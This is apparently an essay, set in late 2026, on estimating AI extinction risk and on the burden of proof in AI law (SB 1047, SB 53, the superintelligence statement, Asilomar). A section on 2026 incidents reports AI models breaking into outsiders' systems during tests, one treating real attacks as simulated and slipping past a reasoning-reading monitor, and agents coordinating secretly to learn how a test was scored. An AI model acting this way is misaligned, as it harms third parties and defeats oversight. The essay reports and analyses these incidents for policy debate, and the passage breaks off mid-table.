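*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) uses supervolcanoes to illustrate the difficulty. Suppose a planet like Earth has a 50% chance of a giant eruption over a million years, and its inhabitants have a 10% chance of surviving one. Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 have an eruption, and the inhabitants survive on 50 of those. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, and only 50 of these, or about 9%, have traces of an eruption. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. If eruptions always killed everyone, no inhabitants would find a trace of one, however common eruptions were.

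Ćirković and colleagues conclude that historical estimates of the risk from events that would certainly kill everyone deserve no confidence. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is itself evidence. Suppose that some planets have a 50% chance of a fatal eruption every million years, while others have a 1% chance. After ten million years, people will remain on about 1 in 1,000 of the dangerous planets and 90% of the safer ones. Someone alive on a planet after that time therefore has evidence, with a likelihood ratio of over 900, that it is one of the safer ones.

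Thomas imagines a Martian who has watched Earth from a safe distance. She would have seen life on Earth die out if it had, so its survival gives her some evidence about the risk. People on Earth know the same facts about eruptions, and Thomas sees no reason for them to draw a different conclusion just because they would not have been around to see an extinction.

He also compares two studies of diet. A researcher who seeks out ten 100-year-olds learns nothing about their diet from the fact that none of them died young. But a researcher who chose ten children at random and later found them all alive at 100 would learn a great deal. Ćirković and colleagues are right that survivors of a 50% risk would usually find few eruptions in their past. However, survivors who find few eruptions shouldn't multiply the number by 5.5, because planets where eruptions really are rare are much more likely to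 have survivors.

Thomas's argument seems the stronger one, though he acknowledges that it depends on disputed assumptions about how people should reason from their own existence. It also makes humanity's long history useful. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, start from the fact that our species is at least 200,000 years old. If the yearly extinction rate is μ, the chance of lasting t years is:

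e^(−μt)

If natural causes had a 1 in 14,000 chance of driving humanity extinct each year, the chance of humanity surviving 200,000 years would be about one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the yearly risk from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, and probably below 1 in 87,000.

They also checked how much a selection effect could distort the result. Suppose people could study their past only after some lucky development, such as language. If extinction usually came within about 1,000 years, the few species that developed language in time would see only a short history, so a 200,000-year history would still be evidence of a low extinction risk. In their simplest model, the selection effect never raised the upper limit on the yearly risk by as much as a factor of two. It could remove the evidence entirely if observers always took nearly 200,000 years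 to appear, but the researchers find such a rigid schedule implausible.

This is reassuring about volcanoes, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they can offer no similar guarantee about dangers our ancestors never faced. Nobody has yet lived alongside AI far more intelligent than people, so even if Thomas is right about volcanoes, the record provides no direct evidence that such AI is safe.

### Near misses and other species

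People can learn about some deadly risks without experiencing the worst outcome. Astronomers can look for large asteroids directly and estimate how often they hit Earth from the number of small impacts. Biologists can study extinct species, which make up over 99% of all species that have ever existed. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that their upper limits on the natural rate of human extinction were consistent with how long other mammal species and early human species had lasted.

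Near misses are also informative. CodeSOTA, a website with an explainer on the selection effect, lists three from the nuclear age: the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a Soviet false alarm in 1983 and a Norwegian rocket launch in 1995. If each had a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war all three times would have been 0.9^3, or 73%. Someone who counted only the nuclear wars since 1945 would miss this risk of about one in four. The 10% is only an illustration, though, and a nuclear war might not have killed everyone.

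The selection effect can still distort the record of near misses. In the volcano example, survivors find too few eruptions because most eruptions leave nobody to find them. The effect disappears only for warning events that could not themselves have killed everyone, such as a small asteroid impact or a laboratory accident.

### Can anyone put a number on the risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They consider three ways to justify such an estimate.

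One way to estimate extinction risk from AI is to generalize from past cases, as car insurers do when they judge a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers. People have suggested several reference classes for AI, including animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

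Another basis for estimating a probability is deduction from a reliable theory. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids in a similar way. They know how the frequency of impacts falls with size, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture. With AI, the unknowns concern technical progress and government, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

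That leaves subjective probability, a forecaster's own judgment. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave numbers close to zero. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

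A good track record is weak evidence that someone can estimate extinction risk, because ordinary forecasts hardly test a person's judgment of very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one perfect and the other perfect except that it never gives a probability below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. Showing reliably which is better would take around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method and around a trillion with another.

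Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to be very powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They accept that there could be biases in the other direction but do not examine them. In their view, the burden of proof falls on those who use high estimates to justify restricting people's freedom, since a government should be able to explain such restrictions to the public.

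Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of precise numbers is persuasive, but they also say that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, and that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident about what would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor do give reasons, for example that controls on powerful AI would leave people unprepared when somebody got around them. But much like people who fear extinction, they are reasoning about causes without a track record or an established theory.

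Narayanan and Kapoor also find rough numbers useful at times. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI disaster at only 15%. They remarked that this was about a thousand times higher than any figure they would call optimistic.

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends the use of probabilities for rare and unique events, including in policy. Hickman works for the forecasting site Metaculus, so she has a professional interest in the question. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggests describing ignorance separately from chance. If a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides that nobody has seen, the chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 and could be as high as 4 in 6. A range like this represents what is known more accurately than a single number, and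 decision-makers can still use it.

How precisely a government needs to know the risk of extinction depends on the measure it is considering. With 8 billion people alive, a 0.38% chance of extinction means about 30 million expected deaths, and a 3% chance means 240 million. Either figure would justify a fairly cheap measure that reduced the risk substantially. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of calculation because, with so many lives at stake, even a groundless estimate of 1% can seem to justify stopping AI development altogether. Their warning is sensible for drastic measures, but much less so for cheap ones.

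### Yampolskiy and Bengio reverse the burden

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks developers have to show that their systems are safe. In his 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, he reports finding no proof that people can control AI much more intelligent than themselves. He thinks developers should establish that they can control such AI before they build it.

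Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, writes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that the stakes call for "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". He finds that the usual reassurances fall far short of that standard, including the claims that AI merely predicts the next word and that companies will naturally build well-behaved machines. He says nobody can show him a method that reliably controls even current systems.

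Bengio treats uncertainty as a reason for caution. Before ChatGPT, he and most other AI researchers expected machines with its abilities to be decades away. Laws and treaties take years to put in place, so a government that waits until it knows when dangerous AI will arrive may not have them in time. He explicitly appeals to the precautionary principle, a family of rules for protecting people before science has established the harm.

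Critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs everything else. Bengio replies that the probability is not tiny and the loss need not be infinite. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause harm on the scale of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor would dismiss that figure, since they think policymakers should ignore surveys that simply combine researchers' guesses. Bengio agrees that such polls are not enough to set policy, but he thinks an expert's intuition carries some information, as an economist's long-term forecast does.

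These demands for proof concern different decisions. Yampolskiy wants proof before a company builds a superintelligent system, Bengio wants it before society stops worrying, and Narayanan and Kapoor want it before a government restricts AI. A government could satisfy Bengio by funding a great deal of safety research without restricting anyone.

Yampolskiy's disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is sharper. He demands proof that superintelligent AI is safe but doubts that anyone can control it, so his standard would in practice rule out building it. Narayanan and Kapoor would in practice rule out restrictions based on a probability of extinction, because they ask for a justification of that probability that they doubt anyone can give. Neither standard helps anyone decide what to do when the evidence improves but remains incomplete, which is the most likely situation.

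### Eight weeks of argument between skeptics and worriers

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed strongly about the risk of extinction from AI and asked them to find out why. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the institute's report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The skeptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts on AI or related subjects. The concerned group had eleven experts, whom the researchers found through Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and through the effective altruism movement.

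The participants read background material, wrote forecasts, and argued online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

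| Question | Median skeptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people in over 95% of economically relevant fields of thought by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction or other very severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

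The groups ended up only slightly closer, and the arguments were not the only reason they moved. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because the public and policymakers were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. To move from the skeptics' final estimate to the concerned group's, a person would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208.

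Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much of it either. The researchers asked participants to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of participants, the answer would be expected to narrow a 22.7-percentage-point gap by only 1.2 points, or about 5%.

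Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to broader views of the world. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes extinction within a few decades unlikely. The concerned group reasoned from what happened when a more intelligent species arrived, as when humans reached new continents and many of the large mammals there died out. The concerned group also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than the skeptics did, who wanted to see dangerous behavior in practice.

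Both groups used precedent but chose different reference classes. The skeptics relied on the many decades in which humanity survived, though none of them included a machine smarter than people. The concerned group relied on the large difference in intelligence between humans and mammoths. But people design AI systems and can test them before release, which mammoths could not do with humans. The study did not measure how much of the gap between the groups came from these choices. It also cannot show how common each view is, because it had only 22 participants and the researchers chose them for their disagreement.

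The table shows that nearly everyone expected AI to surpass people at most intellectual work this century, and that the skeptics thought terrible outcomes fairly likely over a thousand years. The two sides disagreed mainly about how fast things would happen and whether people would respond in time, and less about whether AI would become powerful. One skeptic wrote that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

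*Risk Analysis* later published a version of the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). A September 2025 follow-up to the 2022 tournament found that the superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to test results that AI then achieved, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

That is another reason to distrust the superforecasters' sense of how fast AI will improve. It is a weaker reason to distrust their extinction estimates, because participants in the 2023 study did not expect progress on most abilities to change their minds much. The skeptics said they would take real demonstrations of dangerous behavior more seriously.

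### Models that entered real systems

Some demonstrations came in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations. The company had been testing the models' hacking skills with exercises that required finding a hidden piece of information. It told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January.

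The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company, assumed that the company was part of the exercise and carried on. An internal research model stopped once it realized that its target was real, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran parts of the test. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public code library, and 15 real systems ran it. The model kept writing that everything was simulated, despite strong evidence that it wasn't.

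Anthropic at first judged the incidents to be closer to operational failures than model failures, but changed its mind after further study. When researchers edited Mythos 5's surroundings to look more real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm but attacked anyway. It stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* instead attributes the incidents to the way companies outsource their tests, since the same contractor had built all four tests. Both explanations can be true, because a sealed test would have prevented the break-ins without making the models more careful.

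The incidents also show that a record can look clean because nobody has noticed the problems, so how reassuring a lack of known incidents is depends on how well incidents are detected. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. METR agreed, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. An early version of the same model had broken into outside systems during a test in January, and Anthropic discovered this only in August, after its first search had missed it. The discovery does not refute METR's assessment, which concerned public use, where extra safeguards apply.

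The argument that AI could cause extinction has four steps. Somebody must build AI far more capable than people, the AI must act against people's interests, people must fail to notice or stop it, and the damage must be permanent and worldwide. The incidents support parts of the second and third steps. Bengio warned in 2024 that an AI with a difficult goal and an imprecise safety rule would look for readings of the rule that let it reach the goal. Mythos 5 did something similar when it treated a real attack as a harmless part of an exercise.

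Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed the problem, and one of its monitoring systems would probably have missed Mythos 5's attack. That monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which described the environment as simulated, compared with about half when researchers removed the reasoning. However, newer monitors caught the attack reliably. Newer models also took severely harmful actions in about 30% of reruns of a similar test, down from about 80% for Mythos 5.

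The incidents do not support the claim that AI will become far more capable than people, or that it could kill everyone. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned task, worked together or tried to hide what they were doing. None of them copied itself out of the company's control. A single person could have carried out most of the attacks, which often relied on weak passwords and other basic flaws.

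Coordination between AI agents does have a precedent. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized message board, and that 700 joined the attack. They were apparently trying to find out how the test was scored. This is closer to what the skeptics of 2023 said would worry them, but the agents were pursuing a narrow aim.

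Harmful, unauthorized action by AI therefore now has precedents, and researchers can count such incidents, study their causes and check whether they become rarer. The incidents have a limited effect on the probability of extinction, however. If someone gives each of the four steps a 50% chance, assuming that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is about 6%. If the incidents raised the second step to 90%, the total would rise to about 11%, and even certainty about that step would only double the original figure.

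## Laws and proposals that decide who must show safety

Lawmakers writing an AI law must decide what developers have to show about their models and whether a model stays in use when the evidence is unclear, even if they disagree about the chance of extinction. A developer might have to show nothing until somebody sues. Or it might have to publish its safety plans, let outsiders check them, get permission before releasing a model, or stop work until scientists agree that the work is safe. Most proposals combine several of these duties.

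### Liability and permissionless innovation

A company can usually sell a new product without prior approval. If the product injures someone, the victim can sue, but will normally lose unless they show by a preponderance of the evidence that the product was defective or the company was careless, and that this caused the injury.

The early internet faced even fewer restrictions. In 1996 the US Congress protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users posted, and the following year the Clinton administration announced that private companies should lead the growth of online commerce. Supporters call this approach permissionless innovation. The policy analyst Adam Thierer, who published a book with that title in 2014, wants experiments with new technology "permitted by default" unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm.

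The case for permissionless innovation relies partly on how little anyone knows about a technology at the start. Nobody in 1995 could have told a regulator what people would use the web for, so a regulator who insisted on proof of safety would have blocked many things that turned out well. People who miss out on a product that never appears also don't know to complain. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half after a 1962 law made approval harder. Drug research was also becoming less productive per dollar, which probably explains some of the fall, but some patients probably went without a useful drug.

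Much of AI resembles the early internet. If a chatbot gives someone a bad recipe, it does little harm and the company can correct the mistake within days. The comparison is weaker for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded or a disease that has begun to spread. The internet's history also weakens the case for leaving companies alone. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, cites social media and foreign interference online as cases in which Congress left technology companies to regulate themselves and failed the public.

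Liability alone also gives a company too little reason to prevent a disaster it could not pay for, or one that would leave nobody alive to sue. Suppose a company worth $100 billion can spend $2 billion to remove a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the spending is worthwhile for society. But the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected liability is only $1 billion, and it saves money by taking the risk.

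### Disclosure and outside audits

A disclosure law requires a company to publish facts about its product, such as a food's ingredients, but does not require it to show that the product is safe. A developer could publish alarming test results and still release the model, unless another law stopped it. Disclosure suits AI in one respect, because developers hold most of the evidence. But few people could judge a report on whether a model deceives its testers, which is much harder to act on than a label saying that a food contains peanuts.

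Audits add an outside check on what a company publishes. Companies that sell shares to the public must have their accounts audited, but they choose and pay the auditor themselves, which can make the auditor reluctant to challenge them. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for consulting, and it approved accounts that hid enormous debts. AI developers could put their auditors under the same pressure.

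Another problem with AI audits is that auditors have no agreed test of safety, whereas accountants have rules for what accurate accounts look like. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in favor of licensing private auditors, concedes that "the tests don't exist yet" and that nobody can say how much testing is enough. It expresses the hope that a market for audits would attract the money and talent to invent them. That may happen, but until it does, an audit can show only that a model passed the tests its auditor thought of.

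It is also unclear who should test the models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a blueprint for regulation, points out that because there are only about five leading developers, the government might test their models faster and more independently than a new private industry could. But a testing requirement would be effective only if the government agency had enough staff and equipment to keep up with every release.

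### Approval before release

Medicines are the most familiar example of approval before release. A 1938 American law, passed after a poisonous medicine killed about a hundred people, required drug makers to send evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration. They could start selling if the agency did not object within 60 days. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress began requiring evidence that a drug worked and the agency's approval before sale. A drug now stayed off the market if the agency did nothing.

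Drug trials begin with a few people and expand if nothing goes wrong. If none of 3,000 patients has a certain side effect, researchers can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than about 1 patient in 1,000. AI companies can also begin with a small release, but unlike drugs, AI models sometimes recognize a test and may behave differently because of it. Drug trials also mostly endanger people who agreed to take part, whereas Anthropic's models broke into outsiders' systems without their consent during testing, before a rule about release would have applied.

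Aircraft makers have to meet a much stricter standard. Regulators expect failures that would destroy a large airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this with 95% confidence from flight data alone, a maker would need 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of nonstop flying by one plane. Engineers therefore calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts. If each of two independent systems fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion.

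Nobody can yet do this for AI. A neural network does not divide into parts with known failure rates, and two copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistake, so one is a poor backup for the other. The billion-hour standard is therefore a bad model for AI law, at least for now, though regulators could still copy how aviation authorities investigate accidents and share the results.

Nuclear plants need permission earlier, since the operator must satisfy regulators before building the reactor and again before running it. Requiring early permission suits AI if training a model or using it inside the company could be dangerous. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes hazard levels for AI, each with its own safeguards, modeled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. It also proposes placing examiners inside the companies. However, AI researchers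 cannot measure when a model becomes dangerous in the way that a regulator can weigh the plutonium in a building and compare it with the amount known to sustain a chain reaction.

### SB 1047 and the veto

In 2024, California came close to enacting a fairly demanding law, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, argued that people have a history of waiting for technology to do harm and then "wringing our hands", according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill.

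The standard of proof weakened as the bill moved through the legislature. In the first version, developers could avoid many duties if they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability. A later version required "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk. In August 2024, after objections from Anthropic and others, Wiener changed this to "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases.

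The final text required developers to "take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that "poses an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm". Critical harms included mass deaths from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Before training a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) notes that the shutdown duty applied only to models the developer directly controlled. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause a critical harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

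SB 1047 would not have required an official to approve a model. The state attorney general could have sued over a violation that did harm or created an imminent danger, but would have had to show that the developer broke the law. A developer that had tested a model carefully and taken sensible precautions could therefore have released it even if nobody knew whether it was dangerous. The bill was closer to a liability law with a list of required precautions than to the approval process for medicines.

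Opponents still thought the bill required too much. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared AI to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and argued that governments should regulate harmful uses instead of the technology. This is a good argument about motors, because a motor adds little to what a bomb maker could already do, but it is less convincing if a model supplies most of the skill someone needs to build a weapon. The California Chamber of Commerce said in a statement that the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered the state's lead in AI.

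Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. That is a reason to cover some smaller models too, but hardly to exempt the largest. He also complained that the bill ignored whether people used a model for important decisions or in high-risk settings. The setting matters a great deal when a model helps diagnose patients, but less when the worry is that anyone with access could misuse it.

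Newsom's main objection was about evidence. He agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he wanted a law "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". This standard is reasonable in that such an analysis can use trends in what AI is able to do, before anyone has died. But Newsom did not explain how much evidence would be enough. Until somebody met his standard, developers would have none of the bill's duties. Those duties included testing their models and letting auditors in, which would have produced some of the evidence he wanted.

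Economic Security California Action, which co-sponsored the bill, said in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that the veto gave up the country's best chance to put responsible limits on AI. In July 2026, the office of Congressman Ted Lieu (2026) announced a bill from one Democrat and one Republican that would bring back one of those limits by requiring developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down.

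### The expert report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise the state. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, rejected the idea that only past harm counts as evidence. The experts drew on three historical cases and pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage.

American tobacco companies spent decades publicly denying that smoking caused cancer, despite evidence from their own research that it did. Outsiders struggled to prove the case partly because the companies held so much of the evidence, and many internal documents became public only through lawsuits in the 1990s. Energy companies had similar knowledge about climate change. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues found in 2023 that 63% to 83% of the warming projections made by Exxon's scientists between 1977 and 2003 were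 accurate, while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty of the science. The internet had a different problem, because its designers built it for a small group of users who mostly trusted one another, and adding security later was difficult and expensive.

Tobacco and energy are good precedents for requiring developers to produce evidence, because AI companies also know far more about their products than anyone else does. But the tobacco companies were hiding a danger they understood, while AI companies often don't understand their own models, so disclosure can't reveal dangers that nobody has found. The choice of cases also favors regulation, since governments acted late in all three. Someone who chose nuclear power could have argued that strict rules made a fairly safe source of energy too expensive to build, and that people burned more coal as a result.

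The experts recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". California adopted much of it in September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. Under this law, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report when it releases a new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

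So developers have to publish a framework for handling risk and follow it, but they don't have to convince anyone that a model is safe, and they can release it even if the evidence is inconclusive. They also choose their own tests and decide what counts as passing, although a company that published a very lax framework would embarrass itself.

In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues reviewed California's SB 53 a year after it passed. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in bad rules and acting late may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to reduce this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. They report that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, and that some dangers people called hypothetical in 2025, such as models breaking into outside databases, are now documented. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a coauthor,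 also helped lead California's expert report, so the group was partly reviewing its own idea.

A disclosure deadline of 15 days after discovery doesn't limit how long discovery takes. Anthropic's January break-in went undiscovered for seven months. Delays like this are the best argument for adding outside auditors to a disclosure law.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous uses of technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Early signatories included Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Prince Harry, and more than 100,000 people have since signed.

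The statement puts the whole burden of proof on people who want to build superintelligence. The prohibition would continue until both scientists and the public were convinced, so it would stay in place if the evidence remained inconclusive. Under SB 53, a developer could go ahead despite the same uncertainty.

Critics object that nobody could ever meet this standard. Researchers can't test a superintelligence before it exists, and they may never be able to develop a theory that predicts its behavior. People who disagree about AI are also hard to persuade, as the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study showed. If "broad" consensus means nearly everyone has to agree, a small group of doubters could keep the prohibition in place forever, and the world would lose whatever cures and inventions superintelligence might have brought.

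Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, replied that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He described it as a demand for adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think might cause human extinction. Supporters can add that researchers could learn a lot from systems weaker than superintelligence, and that consensus does not have to be unanimous. Scientists reached a broad consensus that smoking causes cancer although some continued to deny it. If it is impossible to show that a superintelligence would be safe, many people would take that as a reason not to build one.

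This reply is convincing as long as the alternative is a serious risk of killing everyone. But it does not address two practical gaps in the statement. The statement names nobody to judge whether a consensus exists, and it gives no test for when an AI project becomes an attempt to build superintelligence. If AI improves gradually, as Christiano expects, a company could approach superintelligence through a series of models without any one of them obviously breaking the rule. A law would need a measurable limit, such as a limit on computing power or on the share of AI research that AI does by itself.

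Governments would also have to enforce the prohibition in several countries at once, because if only the most cautious countries obeyed, others would build superintelligence with less care. Supporters of permissionless innovation often raise this problem, which is a stronger argument against a national prohibition than against a treaty.

Public support for caution seems strong. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute released with the statement, 64% of American adults said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. The institute was campaigning for that answer, but other polls have also found support for caution. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions a poll by its own publisher, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*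 (Irwin, 2026) reports that in September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence.

### What happened at Asilomar

Scientists have paused their own work before. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus might spread cancer. Researchers appear to have respected the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide what to do next.

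They agreed to match the precautions to the suspected danger, without agreeing that the experiments were safe. Low-risk work could go on in an ordinary laboratory, riskier work needed sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside, and the most dangerous experiments would have to wait. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules in 1976 and began relaxing them a few years later, as experiments showed less danger than feared.

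The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted only about seven months because its organizers asked for much less than the Statement on Superintelligence does. They needed agreement on precautions, and could leave the question of safety open while they collected evidence. Some of the scientists involved, including James Watson, later thought they had overreacted. The lack of disasters doesn't show whether they had, since we would expect few disasters whether the experiments were harmless or the precautions worked.

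Public consent came separately, and only in some places. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT, and a panel of local residents spent several months questioning scientists. The panel recommended letting the work continue with extra safeguards, and the council agreed. This is a small precedent for how a community can give "public buy-in".

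As with AI, experts at Asilomar warned about their own field before anyone had been hurt. But other conditions were much easier in 1975. The researchers were few, most depended on government grants that officials could withdraw, and little money was at stake. They could also test the danger on mice, using weakened bacteria in closed laboratories. AI companies compete for enormous profits, and their models have already escaped from tests meant to contain them. An AI pause that relied on goodwill would probably be harder to keep.

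### Federal proposals by December 2026

American politicians have gone back and forth on whether advanced AI systems should need approval before release. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once advocated licenses for powerful models. The federal government later opposed even state laws on AI, and lawmakers who still wanted rules mostly settled on published safety frameworks. But in September 2025, two senators proposed a bill that would bar the sale of advanced systems across state lines until they met safety criteria in a Department of Energy program, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

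The break-ins of 2026 revived support for the idea. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate that the government, not the companies, should set binding standards, and that independent audits should be mandatory. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block models.

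Anthropic had meanwhile drafted its own bill, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it found a "foreseeable, imminent" risk that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Independent evaluators would check the models, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

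That standard would be hard for the government to meet. Suppose officials saw a 5% chance that a model would help someone kill 10,000 people in the next few years. The expected toll would be 500 deaths, but officials might not be able to show that the danger was imminent. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. But a vague power to block models could let officials punish companies they dislike, so it is reasonable to require a stated reason. A better rule would let officials act on a lower probability when the possible harm is larger.

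By early December, three bills in Congress were competing with this approach. Hashim and colleagues say each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What has to be shown, and by whom | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
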